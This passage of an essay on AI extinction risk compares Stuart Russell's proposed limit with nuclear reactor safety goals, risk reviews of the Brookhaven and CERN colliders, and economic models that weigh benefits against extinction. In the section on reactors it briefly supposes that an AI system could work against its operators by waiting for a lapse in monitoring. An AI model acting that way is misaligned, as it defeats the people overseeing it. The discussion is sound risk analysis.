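Regulators do not require it on paper either, at least for meltdowns. This table compares Russell's limit for AI with the figures that come closest to his description:

| Figure | What it covers | Status | How much stricter Russell's limit is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | Core damage, United States | Benchmark | 10,000 times |
| 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year | Large early release, United States | Guideline | 1,000 times |
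| 1 in 1 million per reactor-year | Large release, United States | Suggested in 1986, never defined | 100 times |
| 1 in 2 million per plant-year | Prompt death of an average person within a mile | Health objective | 50 times |
| 1 in 10 million per year | Large release, France and Russia | As listed in *Upper bounds on tolerable risk* | 10 times |
| 1 in 100 million per year | Death of one person | Proposed in 1981, not adopted | The same |

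Core damage is the closest thing in these documents to a meltdown. *Upper bounds on tolerable risk* lists limits for it from six countries and an international advisory group, and all are either one in 10,000 or one in 100,000. Russell's usual figure for a meltdown is at least 100 times stricter than any of them. His figure matches the French and Russian figures for a large release, so he may have confused the two events. He may also have had in mind the calculated risks of the newest designs, which the NRC puts at no more than a tenth of those of operating reactors, but these are estimates for particular designs rather than limits that all reactors must meet.

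The figure of one in 100 million in the last row comes from Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body. He proposed it as a target for designers, with an upper limit 10,000 times higher. The NRC's history also gives his target as 0.1 deaths per million people, or one in ten million, so even this match is doubtful.

Another difference is that the American benchmark applies to each reactor, while Russell's limit appears to cover all AI development. If each of the world's roughly 400 reactors had a one in 10,000 chance of core damage a year, we would expect core damage at one of them about once every 25 years.

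Russell's figure for a meltdown is too low, but he also adjusts it too little for extinction, and these mistakes partly cancel out. Correcting the reactor figure therefore does not by itself make his limit too strict. In his interview with Whitworth, he put the limit for extinction 10 to 100 times below the figure for a meltdown. Applying the same reduction to the corrected figure of one in 10,000 gives a limit between one in 100,000 and one in a million. Even a factor of 100 is a very small adjustment for the difference between a meltdown, which may kill nobody, and the death of eight billion people.

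### From one death to eight billion

Limits on individual risk are too lenient for extinction because they ignore how many people die together. Extinction kills everyone, so each person's risk of dying that way equals the probability of extinction. A regulator who applied the American objective for prompt deaths would therefore allow a one in two million chance of extinction per year, and one who applied the British lower line would allow one in a million. The NRC's advisers pointed out in 1985 that even the cancer objective was an individual goal, "because it is not related to the number of persons affected".

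Some regulators and engineers therefore set a lower permitted frequency for accidents with worse consequences. F. R. Farmer of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority suggested such a scheme for reactors in 1967, measuring consequences by the amount of radioactive iodine released. The British nuclear rules listed in *Upper bounds on tolerable risk* set radiation limits in steps. A fault more likely than one in 1,000 per year may expose someone outside the site to no more than one millisievert, while a fault less likely than one in 10,000 per year may expose them to up to 100 millisieverts.

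When the consequence is deaths, the limit becomes a line on a graph of frequency against number of deaths. If *F*₀ is the limit for an accident with *N*₀ deaths, the limit for *N* deaths is

*F* = *F*₀ × (*N*₀ / *N*)ᵃ

where *a* sets how steeply the line falls. If *a* is 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer, and the expected deaths stay the same. American guidelines for dams include lines of this kind. If *a* is more than 1, each death in a large accident counts for more than a death in a small one. The NRC's advisers proposed 1.2 in 1980 for early deaths, so that an accident that killed 1,000 people would count as about 4,000 separate deaths.

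The British figure usually quoted as a starting point is that an accident killing 50 people or more should be no likelier than one in 5,000 a year at a single site. That amounts to 0.01 expected deaths a year. Eight billion is 160 million times 50, so with *a* equal to 1 the limit for extinction is 1.25 in a trillion, or one in 800 billion per year. The next table applies the same method to other starting points and slopes:

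| Starting point | Value of *a* | Yearly limit for eight billion deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 50 deaths at 1 in 5,000 (British) | 1 | 1 in 800 billion |
| The same | 1.2 | 1 in 35 trillion |
| The same | 2 | about 1 in 10²⁰ |
| 100 cancer deaths at 1 in 10,000 (General Atomic, lenient version) | 1 | 1 in 800 billion |
| 0.1 cancer deaths at 1 in 10,000 (General Atomic, strict version) | 1 | 1 in 800 trillion |
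| 0.1 deaths a year per 1,000 megawatts (Atomic Industrial Forum) | 1 | 1 in 80 billion |

The limit depends far more on the slope, *a*, than on the starting point. A tenfold error in the British figure would change the limit by a factor of ten, but raising *a* from 1 to 2 makes it 160 million times stricter.

On any of these readings, Russell's limit looks lenient. It is 8,000 times higher than the result in the first row, and it allows about 80 expected deaths a year, compared with 0.01 under the British figure. Extrapolating from the British starting point gives one in 100 million only if *a* is about 0.52. That would mean counting a death in an extinction as much less important than a death in an explosion at a chemical works, which hardly anyone would defend.

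Russell's figure could be defended, though, because the British limit covers one site and a country accepts many. If 8,000 sites worldwide each ran at the limit, they would together cause the same 80 expected deaths a year. Someone who sees advanced AI as a worldwide activity, comparable to all hazardous industry together, could reasonably give it the larger allowance, while someone who sees it as the project of a few companies would give it an allowance closer to that of a few sites.

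None of these lines was drawn with anything like extinction in mind. General Atomic reasoned that accidents rarer than one in a million per reactor-year were 99% certain never to happen during the American nuclear programme, so it did not expect them to affect public health. That cutoff is sensible if the remaining 1% is a chance of a bad accident, but not if it is a chance of extinction. The line in current guidance for advanced reactors goes down to about one in two million per plant-year, and NRC staff warn that it is not a regulatory limit. HSE's guidance on major hazards shows that it did not enforce reductions in purely societal risk at sites where the possible deaths were in the tens or hundreds.

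A count of deaths also leaves out some of what people care about. NRC staff noted in 1997 that Chernobyl had shown land contamination to be a major consequence of a nuclear accident, but the Commission has never adopted a safety goal for it. The omission is larger for extinction, because the formula gives the deaths of the last 1,000 people the same weight as any other 1,000 deaths.

The extrapolation is therefore weak support for any exact figure. It would be odd to let a developer take a risk of one in 800 billion but not one in 700 billion. The extrapolation is better evidence against very lenient limits. A limit of one in 1,000, which Saunders suggested for the 1945 nuclear test, would mean eight million expected deaths per year or per test, and no industrial safety rule comes close to allowing that.

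### Where the comparison with reactors fails

Even the right limit would be hard to apply to AI. To check a reactor against a nuclear limit, regulators need a calculation of its risk, and nobody knows enough about AI systems to do the same for them. Engineers design a reactor from parts they understand, so they can work out how a stuck valve would affect the cooling. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) points out that AI developers have no such blueprint, because a system's internal workings come from training. An analyst could still list ways an AI system might escape control, but would have little basis for saying that the list was nearly complete.

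Reactor analysts can also estimate how often a component such as a pump fails, because operators have run thousands of pumps for decades. The closest equivalent to this data in AI is a score on a test of capability or behaviour. Touzet and colleagues regard capability scores as inputs to a risk model, since a score gives little information about who will use the system or what will happen when they do. A reactor also stays much the same for 40 years, while developers may replace an AI model within months, and the old model's record may be a poor guide to the new one.

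A deeper problem is that component failures are accidental, while harm from AI may be deliberate. The Commission left sabotage out of its 1983 goals because it saw no basis for measuring the risk, and promised to keep that risk very low by other means. Misuse of AI by terrorists is much like sabotage in this respect, as is an AI system that works against its operators. A capable AI system might wait for a lapse in monitoring before it acts, whereas a pump does not choose to break while its backup is out for maintenance. An analyst who multiplies the failure rates of two safeguards would then get a figure that is far too low.

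Nuclear engineers reach very small probabilities by multiplying larger ones. In 1980 the NRC's advisers doubted that anyone could show with high confidence that the frequency of a core melt was much below one in 10,000, given sabotage, earthquakes and multiple failures. They therefore proposed a separate limit on how often a melt would lead to a large release. An AI developer might similarly try to reach one in 100 million by combining four safeguards that each fail one time in 100. But if a single flaw had a one in 10,000 chance of defeating all four, the true risk would be at least 10,000 times that target, even if each safeguard looked good on its own.

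Touzet and colleagues think that developers can adapt the tools of reactor analysis to AI, using expert judgement where data are missing. But they find that all five industries they studied, including nuclear power, combine probabilities with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. They say that present AI systems are too opaque to provide strong guarantees.

Like reactor regulators before 1975, AI regulators today have no way to calculate the risk. The reactor regulators relied on pessimistic assumptions, strong containment and sites far from cities. The first two may have counterparts in AI, but distance would not protect people from an event that could kill everyone.

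## Deriving a figure from the risk reviews of physics experiments

A few physics experiments have raised the possibility of killing everyone at once, so they are a closer precedent for extinction risk than reactors are. Physicists have reviewed that possibility several times since the 1940s. Adrian Kent of Cambridge University criticized their reviews and also worked out how low the probability should be to be tolerable.

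### The first atomic bomb

At Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, scientists worried that an explosion might start a chain reaction in the air or the oceans and burn up the world. Arthur Compton, after whom Tegmark named the Compton constant, discussed this with the writer Pearl Buck in an interview that *American Weekly* published in 1959. According to Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), Compton said he had decided to stop the tests if the chance of global catastrophe proved greater than three in a million. The calculated chance was slightly lower than that.

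If the story is true, it is a rare case of someone applying a limit on extinction risk to a real decision. The limit was lenient. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of extinction meant about 7,000 expected deaths. The limit was also 300 times the risk that Russell would allow in a whole year.

Nobody has found a calculation that could have produced the number. The Los Alamos analysis by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller contains no numerical probability. They argued from well-established physics that a reaction in the air's nitrogen could not sustain itself, and that reactions in steam from the oceans were even less dangerous. They acknowledged a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in a more complicated way than they had analysed, and recommended further work.

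In April 2000 Kent asked Hans Bethe, a leading physicist on the project, about the figure of three in a million. Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". He thought the conditions for a runaway reaction could not plausibly arise, so there was no meaningful probability to state. Compton never corrected Buck's article, although it exposed him to the charge of gambling with humanity, and Kent infers that Compton probably did give the figure. It may therefore be the risk Compton was willing to accept, but it is worthless as an estimate of the actual risk.

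The Guardian's 2025 article on the Compton constant misstated Compton's number, giving the odds as "slightly less" than one in three million, which is a ninth of three in a million. Tegmark said in the article that his own calculations, modelled on Compton's, gave a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. The Los Alamos analysis is a better model for AI developers than Compton's number, because it named a mechanism and checked whether known physics allowed it.

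### Strange matter at Brookhaven

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, smashes gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. In July 1999, shortly before the collider started, Scientific American printed a letter from a reader who wondered whether it might create tiny black holes that would swallow the planet. In his reply, the physicist Frank Wilczek dismissed the idea but suggested that the collisions might produce strangelets instead. He considered a strangelet disaster "not plausible", according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), but newspapers soon wrote about the end of the world. Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger.

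Protons and neutrons are made of up and down quarks. A third kind, the strange quark, is heavier and normally decays quickly. Some theorists have speculated that matter containing many strange quarks might be more stable than ordinary nuclei. A small lump of this matter is called a strangelet. A negatively charged strangelet would attract and absorb a positively charged nucleus, then capture electrons until its charge was negative again and absorb another nucleus. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999) describes how this might end, with a strangelet that has the mass of the Earth and a radius of about 100 metres.

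In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Marburger's committee (Busza, Jaffe and colleagues, 1999) listed four conditions that would all have to hold for this to happen. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it (strangelets) would have to last long enough to do harm, the collider would have to produce one, and the stable form of strange matter would have to carry a negative charge. The committee thought each condition unlikely. A strangelet is cold and the collisions are extremely hot, so producing one would be like making an ice cube in a furnace. Under one deliberately generous model, the chance of making a typical dangerous strangelet was about 2 in 10³⁵ over the collider's ten-year life.

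That number depends on theory, which might be wrong, so both teams looked for evidence in nature. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, include heavy nuclei and have been hitting the Moon for about five billion years. Busza and colleagues calculated that iron nuclei had struck iron in the Moon's surface about 10²⁸ times, while the Brookhaven collider would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years. If the collider were likely to make one dangerous strangelet in that time, cosmic rays should have made about 10¹⁷ of them on the Moon. The Moon's survival is therefore evidence that the collider is unlikely to make one.

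Dar and colleagues pointed out that a strangelet might survive in the collider even if one made on the Moon would break up. The collider's two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet might emerge almost at rest. On the Moon, a fast nucleus hits a stationary one, so the strangelet might fly off at nearly the speed of light and break up in its next collision. Dar and colleagues therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Some of these collisions would leave slow strangelets, which would drift into the gas that forms new stars and later destroy those stars in explosions like supernovae.

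Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in 1,000 years. From this, Dar and colleagues calculated that the chance of a single collision making a dangerous strangelet is less than one in 10¹⁹. Multiplying by the 2 × 10¹¹ collisions planned over ten years gives an upper bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 50 million.

The next table gives both teams' bounds, using the revised version of the Brookhaven review from 2000. "Gold" includes other very heavy nuclei.

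| Evidence | What the bound assumes | Bound on catastrophe in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| The Moon | Iron hitting iron, at lower energies than RHIC's, is a good guide | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ (1 in 50 billion) |
| The Moon | Only gold hitting iron is a good guide, but lower energies count | 2 × 10⁻⁶ (1 in 500,000) |
| The Moon | Iron hitting iron is a good guide, but only at RHIC's energy | 10⁻⁵ (1 in 100,000) |
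| The Moon | Only gold hitting iron at RHIC's energy is a good guide | No useful bound |
| Supernovae | Strangelets destroy stars quickly | 2 × 10⁻⁸ (1 in 50 million) |
| Brightness of galaxies | Strangelets destroy stars very slowly | 2 × 10⁻⁶ (1 in 500,000) |

The Moon gives its strongest bound when the natural collisions resemble RHIC's least, and gives none when they resemble them most.

### "A comfortable margin of error"

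In the first version of the review, from September 1999, the Moon bounds were all ten times weaker. The committee wrote that two of them, one in 10,000 and one in 50,000, still left "a comfortable margin of error". With six billion people alive, a one in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth means 600,000 expected deaths. Kent thought no sane person would offer such a bound as reassurance, so he suspected the committee had become confused.

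In 2015 he added a guess about how. The Moon's survival sounds very reassuring because it is strong evidence against near-certain disaster, but it is almost no evidence against a one in 10,000 risk. If the collider were almost certain to make a dangerous strangelet, the Moon would have acquired about 10,000 of them and would almost certainly not have survived. If the collider had only a one in 10,000 chance of making one, the Moon would have acquired one on average, and would have had a 37% chance of acquiring none.

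Dar and colleagues made a similar mistake when they wrote that it was safe to run the collider for 500 million years. If the true risk were as high as their bound, the collider would produce one dangerous strangelet every 500 million years on average, and the chance of producing at least one in that time would be about 63%.

After Kent criticised the first version, Busza and colleagues removed the reassuring descriptions and declined to say what upper limit would be acceptable. They also conceded that, on worst-case assumptions, there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" on the probability, but they still found the theoretical arguments compelling.

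Kent found the revision adequate as science but not as public policy. He knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to get the experiment authorised again on the revised evidence, and in April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the original. He understood that the government's authorisation had rested partly on the original. But Brookhaven National Laboratory (1999) reported that Martha Krebs of the Department of Energy had signed the formal approval on 12 August, nearly seven weeks before the date on the review.

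On 6 October, Brookhaven National Laboratory reassured the public in its *Statement on Committee Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at Brookhaven Lab's RHIC* (1999). In it, the committee's chair, Robert Jaffe, said there were "no credible mechanisms" for a catastrophe. The Department of Energy, whose experiment this was, helped to fund the research of all four committee members. A regulator would not normally accept such a panel as independent, although the funding does not make the members' physics wrong.

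### Why a bound is not an estimate

A birdwatcher who spends 1,000 mornings at a lake without seeing a pelican can be 95% confident that pelicans come on fewer than about three mornings in 1,000, but they may never come at all. Someone who watched the same lake for longer, also without seeing one, would get a lower figure.

The collider bounds work the same way. They depend on how many collisions have occurred in nature and how pessimistic the assumptions are. All of them are consistent with a true risk of zero, and Kent accepted that the risk was exactly zero if current theory is correct. Compton's figure of three in a million was different because he presented it as the calculated risk itself.

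Kent suggests testing a bound by asking whether we would go ahead if the true risk were equal to it. If not, the bound alone does not justify the experiment, though it might when combined with other arguments. The test is demanding but reasonable if the developer has the burden of proof. An AI developer whose best upper bound on the probability of takeover was 5% would have to justify taking a 5% risk, even if its best guess was one in a million.

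The birdwatcher also chose a confidence level, 95%, which the committee did not do explicitly. Kent notes that the committee's bounds correspond to an average of one dangerous strangelet on the Moon. For 95% confidence, the average would have to be about three, so each Moon bound would be about three times as high.

Every bound depends on assumptions as well as observations, as Kent argued in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000). If only collisions between two gold-like nuclei make dangerous strangelets, none of the Moon bounds hold. The supernova bound fails if strangelets last for, say, a year, because one made in space would decay long before it reached a star, but one made at Brookhaven could still destroy the Earth. Anyone who relies on a bound of one in 50 million needs to be confident that the chance of its assumptions being false is about that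 small.

Busza and colleagues had already considered some of these possibilities and called them "bizarre" or "highly contrived". They were probably right. A later analysis of lunar soil found no strangelets, and Physics Today's *Strangelets do not exist on the Moon* (2009) reports that this strengthened the case that they do not exist anywhere. It is usually a good use of a physicist's time to dismiss an idea with a 1% chance of being true, but Kent argues that this habit is dangerous when the Earth is at stake. He recommends that one team argue for safety and another look for flaws in the argument, which is the role he took in his own paper.

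### The Large Hadron Collider and the courts

Dar and colleagues also considered the Large Hadron Collider, which CERN, the European physics laboratory, was then building. It would collide lead nuclei at about 30 times the energy of RHIC. Cosmic rays with that much energy are far rarer, so the supernova argument gives a safety margin about 53,000 times smaller. Multiplying their main bound by that factor gives about one in 1,000 over ten years.

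Dar and colleagues suggested relying more on theory in this case. If collisions between iron nuclei are as likely to make strangelets as collisions between lead nuclei, the bound improves by about 11 powers of ten, to roughly one in 100 trillion. Only the assumption about iron differs between the two calculations. In 2008 CERN published another safety review, which again relied heavily on cosmic rays and found no danger, and started the collider that year.

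When a government agency runs the experiment, an American who distrusts its safety review can do very little. Johnson (2016) explains in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* that the federal government is immune from most lawsuits unless Congress has waived its immunity. The Federal Tort Claims Act waives it for some injuries, but not for decisions that the law leaves to an agency's discretion. The Act also provides only compensation after the harm, which would be useless if the experiment caused human extinction. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make rules and decide cases, contains almost nothing about experiments that threaten the public.

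Agencies therefore have to judge their own risks, and Johnson thinks they do it badly. He notes that American regulators often intervene when a private company's activity has a one in a million chance of killing a single person. The Department of Energy started its collider with an upper bound of one in 10,000 on the chance that it would destroy the Earth. The comparison is a little unfair, because the committee also had theoretical arguments and believed the true risk was far lower. But a chemical company with only such a bound would have found it much harder to satisfy regulators.

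Johnson wants courts to hear these cases and judge the risk without deferring to the agency. Private AI companies do not have the government's immunity, so a court could in principle order one to stop. The judge would still have to decide how much risk is too much, a question neither Brookhaven nor its committee had answered.

### Kent's three limits

Kent derived three possible limits on the risk, each stricter than the last. He began with expected deaths, *pN*, where *p* is the probability of catastrophe and *N* is the number of people alive. The certain death of one member of the public would not be negligible, so a negligible risk should mean far less than one expected death. With *N* at six billion, *p* must be well below 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about one in six billion. This limit applies to the whole experiment rather than to each year.

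The argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that a gamble is at least as bad as its average outcome, which is how people behave when they buy insurance. The second is that *N* deaths are at least *N* times as bad as one. Under these assumptions, a 2 × 10⁻⁸ chance of killing six billion people is at least as bad as killing 120 people for certain. Kent was confident that the collider would never have been approved if it had been certain to kill 120 people. Álvaro de Rújula, who helped derive the supernova bound, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. But someone who rejects the multiplication needs some other way to account for how many people would die.

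For his second limit, Kent asked what would be consistent with existing rules on radiation. Britain's National Radiological Protection Board required the annual risk of serious harm from a nuclear waste site to be below one in 100,000, and wanted operators to keep reducing it until it was below one in a million. The accidents in question would typically kill fewer than ten people. Kent took five as a representative number and scaled the lower figure to the whole population:

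10⁻⁶ × 5 / (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ per year

This is about the probability of tossing 50 heads in a row. Kent's method is the same as extrapolating from the British limit for industrial accidents with *a* equal to 1, which gave one in 800 billion. His figure is over 1,000 times stricter because his starting point allows far fewer expected deaths. It has the same weakness, since a rule for one waste site may be too strict for an activity that involves the whole world.

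The third limit includes people who have not been born. Kent supposed that humanity could survive for the Earth's remaining billion years, with a population of ten billion and lives of 100 years. The number of future lives is then

10¹⁰ × 10⁹ / 10² = 10¹⁷

which is ten million times the present population. If those lives count equally, the limit becomes ten million times stricter, or 10⁻²² per year. That is about as likely as 73 heads in a row. If humanity would otherwise last only a million years, the same calculation gives 10⁻¹⁹.

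Kent knew that counting future lives was controversial. It is unclear who is harmed when people never come to exist, and he admitted that every answer has difficulties. His test was to ask whether killing everyone would be far worse than killing almost everyone, even though the number of immediate deaths is nearly the same. Anyone who thinks so must give future lives great weight. Those who see little difference can ignore the third limit, but the second still applies because it depends only on people alive today.

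### The objections he considered

Kent partly accepted the objection that these limits ignore the benefits of the experiment. The chance that physics leads to a discovery that saves many lives could easily be larger than 10⁻¹⁵. But his first limit already allows for benefits, because people who would refuse to let the collider kill 120 people know that it also advances science. He added that benefits can justify a risk but cannot make it negligible, and Brookhaven had told the public that the risk was negligible.

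Others told Kent that such strict limits would halt progress. He replied that industries already work with limits of one in a million, and that nobody had shown that much lower limits were impossible for specific catastrophes. In RHIC's case, he thought more theoretical work and a cautious series of preliminary experiments could almost certainly have lowered the bound on the risk. He accepted that some interesting experiments might have to wait or never happen.

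A third objection is that people accept some danger for a fuller life, such as by climbing mountains or riding motorcycles, so perhaps humanity as a whole should too. Kent answered that public policy counts lives because people seem to share that value more widely, and hold it more strongly, than most others. He did not mention that people cannot opt out of a risk to the whole planet the way they can choose not to climb a mountain.

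### Comparing the risk with nature's

The objection Kent took most seriously is that humanity already lives with natural risks of extinction, so a new risk that is smaller than these should be acceptable. Asteroids are the usual comparison. Astronomers estimated that a ten-kilometre asteroid hits the Earth about once in 100 million years. This might well kill everyone, so Kent put the annual risk of extinction from asteroids at between one in 100 million and one in a billion. Under the "asteroid test", which people at CERN and Brookhaven discussed, an artificial risk is acceptable if it is below about one in a billion per year. A stricter version requires it to be far lower.

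Russell's asteroid comparison therefore has some basis in astronomy. But his figure of one in 100 million is the estimated frequency of the impact, which equals the risk of extinction only if the impact would certainly kill everyone. The usual version of the test is ten times stricter, at one in a billion. RHIC would have failed that version on the supernova bound, which averages one in 500 million per year.

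Kent's main reply was that one risk does not excuse another. Everyone now alive will almost certainly die within 120 years, but a company that killed 10,000 people a year could not defend itself by saying the deaths were barely noticeable among all the others. He also pointed out that asteroid impacts are not unavoidable, since people are working on ways to deflect asteroids. It would be odd to spend money reducing a risk of one in a billion while permitting a new one of the same size. He did not dismiss the test altogether, because many thoughtful people find it reasonable.

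Humanity's survival so far puts an upper limit on the risk from all natural dangers combined, not only asteroids. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the annual probability of natural extinction were *r*, the chance of surviving for *T* years would be about e⁻ʳᵀ. In 2019, the philosopher Toby Ord and two co-authors used this kind of reasoning to conclude that the natural rate is almost certainly below one in 14,000 a year and probably below one in 87,000. At the first rate, humanity would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of lasting this long, and at the second, only a 10% chance.

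The 1986 safety goals of American nuclear regulators allow a plant to add 0.1% to existing risks. Applying that ratio to the upper bound of one in 87,000 on natural extinction risk gives an annual limit of one in 87 million, which is close to Russell's figure. But using an upper bound here is not cautious, because the true natural risk may be far below it. If the true risk were one in a billion, the same rule would give a limit of one in a trillion.

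The evidence from survival is also weaker than it looks, because nobody would be here to do the calculation if humanity had died out. Distant stars are better evidence in this respect, since people could still count supernovae if strangelets were destroying other stars.

The table compares the limits that these arguments suggest:

| Basis | Limit | Compared with Russell's 1 in 100 million per year |
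|---|---|---|
| Compton's reported limit | 3 in 1 million, for the bomb tests | 300 times higher |
| 0.1% of the probable bound on natural extinction | 1 in 87 million per year | About the same |
| Asteroid test, usual version | 1 in 1 billion per year | 10 times lower |
| Less than one expected death | 1 in 6 billion, per experiment | About 60 times lower |
| 0.1% of a natural risk of 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 trillion per year | 10,000 times lower |
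| Consistency with radiation rules | 10⁻¹⁵ per year | 10 million times lower |
| The same, with future generations | 10⁻²² per year | 100 trillion times lower |

Most of the disagreement is about values rather than physics. People who agreed on every fact about asteroids and colliders could still choose limits that differ by a factor of trillions, depending on whether they accept natural risk as a standard and how much they care about future generations. Russell's limit is towards the lenient end of the range.

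### What nature cannot show about AI

Marburger said in Brookhaven National Laboratory's statement that collisions about as energetic as RHIC's had been happening naturally for billions of years, with no sign of a disaster. No natural process trains AI systems, so AI has no equivalent of the Moon, which has survived such collisions. Finding no sign of AI systems that other civilisations had built and lost control of would not bound the probability unless we knew how many civilisations had built advanced AI. There may have been none.

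The nearest substitute is the record of earlier, weaker AI systems. Physicists had a similar record: Dar and colleagues noted that an experiment at CERN had already produced as many collisions between lead nuclei as RHIC would produce between gold nuclei in 100 years, though at lower energy. They did not treat this as proof of safety, because the danger might begin only at higher energies. The same doubt is more serious for AI, because physicists had theoretical reasons to expect fewer strangelets at higher energies, whereas people who worry about AI expect the danger to grow with capability. Millions of harmless conversations with today's chatbots may justify a low estimate of the risk from similar chatbots, but they are weak evidence about a system that can outwit its makers.

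AI developers also have no well-tested theory of how training produces a system's goals. The Brookhaven committee, by contrast, could list the conditions for a disaster and use well-tested physics to argue that each was unlikely. Busza and colleagues could therefore claim that several independent arguments would all have to be wrong for a disaster to happen.

Kent's limits carry over to AI because they depend on how many people would die, not on what kills them. His advice about procedure may be more useful than any of the numbers. He wanted society to agree on an acceptable bound on the risk before anyone proposed a risky experiment, to fund research well in advance on whether the experiment could meet it, and to involve experts with no stake in the result. At Brookhaven, the review came after the approval, and the committee called its margin comfortable without setting a limit.

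## Weighing the risk against benefits, and who may accept it

The limits taken from reactors and colliders depend little on what society gets in return for the risk. A reactor supplies electricity that other types of power station could supply, and a collider supplies knowledge. Supporters of advanced AI expect much more from it, including far higher incomes and cures for most diseases. Economists have a standard method for calculating how much risk such gains would justify, and the results are often more than a million times higher than Russell's limit.

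### Pricing a risk of extinction

Suppose that AI carries a single risk *p* of killing everyone at once, and otherwise makes life better for good. Count death as zero, and let *U*₀ be the value of life without AI and *U*₁ its value with AI. The highest acceptable risk is the one at which the gamble is worth exactly as much as refusing it:

(1 − *p*) × *U*₁ = *U*₀

To use this equation, we need to know how much people value being alive compared with being richer. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) starts by valuing the life of a 40-year-old American with 40 years left at around $10 million, or $250,000 a year. Americans consume about $40,000 a year each, so a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption.

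We also need to know how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer. Economists describe this with a coefficient of risk aversion. When it is 1 (logarithmic utility), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. When it is 2 or 3, wellbeing approaches an upper limit as consumption grows. In the next table, we set present consumption at 1, value a year of life at six times that, and assume that AI raises consumption tenfold.

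| Coefficient | Value of a year at consumption *c* | Now | At ten times the consumption | Acceptable risk | Acceptable risk for unlimited consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + ln *c* | 6 | 8.30 | 28% | Anything short of certainty |
| 2 | 7 − 1/*c* | 6 | 6.90 | 13% | 14% |
| 3 | 6.5 − 1/(2*c*²) | 6 | 6.495 | 8% | 8% |

In the first row, for example, 1 − 6/8.30 is about 28%. With a coefficient of 2, an average American has six-sevenths of the wellbeing that money could bring, so even unlimited wealth would not justify a risk above one in seven.

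### Jones's models

Jones, an economist at Stanford, first asks how long society should run an AI system that raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of ending the world. Another year of AI adds 0.1 of a year's consumption. It also puts at risk a year of life worth six times a year's consumption, so the expected loss is 0.06, which is smaller than the gain. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to their consumption. They should stop running the AI when a year of life is worth ten times their consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

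With logarithmic utility, society should stop after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk of extinction has reached about one in three. With a coefficient of 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk is 4%. But if the annual risk is 2% rather than 1%, the first year brings a loss of 0.12 and a gain of 0.10, so society should never start. Jones says that the 1% and 2% are "completely made up", so the model can't settle whether to build AI, but it does show how much the answer depends on the annual risk, which nobody knows.

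His second model has a one-off risk, as in the worked example, but people would get 2% richer every year even without AI. This makes AI less valuable and roughly halves the acceptable risk when the coefficient is 2. The model also allows for AI that halves death rates, raising life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| Coefficient | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and longer lives |
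|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

In the last two rows, longer lives make more difference than unlimited wealth. Extra wealth is worth less the more a person already has, but in this model a person's 150th year is worth about as much as their 50th. The tolerable risk therefore depends more on whether AI could double lifespans than on how fast it would make the economy grow.

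In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) takes the same idea much further. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since everyone now alive will die without it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Building it then lengthens average remaining life if (1 − *p*) × 1,400 is more than 40, where *p* is the probability of extinction. This is true for any *p* below 97%. If AI medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

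### Why safety rules are so much stricter

Working the economist's method backwards shows how far it is from Russell's limit. A one-off risk of one in 100 million would be worth taking for a permanent rise in consumption of

10⁻⁸ × 6 × $40,000 = $0.0024 a year

for each person, or about a quarter of a cent. Nearly any useful invention would pass that test. The gap does not come from putting a low price on life, since $10 million is a generous figure by world standards. It comes mostly from the assumption that everyone exposed to the risk stands to gain an enormous amount.

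Safety rules make no such assumption. They protect bystanders, such as a family living within a mile of a reactor, who get no more electricity from it than a family 100 miles away. The risk they allow also does not usually rise with the benefit. A factory that makes a life-saving drug may not expose its neighbours to more poison than a paint factory. Regulators expect both to find a safer way of working, and there usually is one.

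The method also treats extinction as a large number of separate deaths. Jones's 4.9% risk of extinction equals about 390 million expected deaths. A risk that large fails the test Kent applied to colliders, since hardly any government would approve a technology certain to kill that many people. Jones acknowledges that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the death of 10% of the population. He notes that many people think the chance of extinction is worse. Adopting that view would lower the acceptable risk.

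### Gains that go to a few

In the worked example, everyone becomes ten times richer. If the same total gain went to only one person in ten, those people would have 91 times as much as before, and everyone else would gain nothing and have no reason to accept any risk. With a coefficient of 2, the acceptable risk for society as a whole would fall from 13% to 1.6%.

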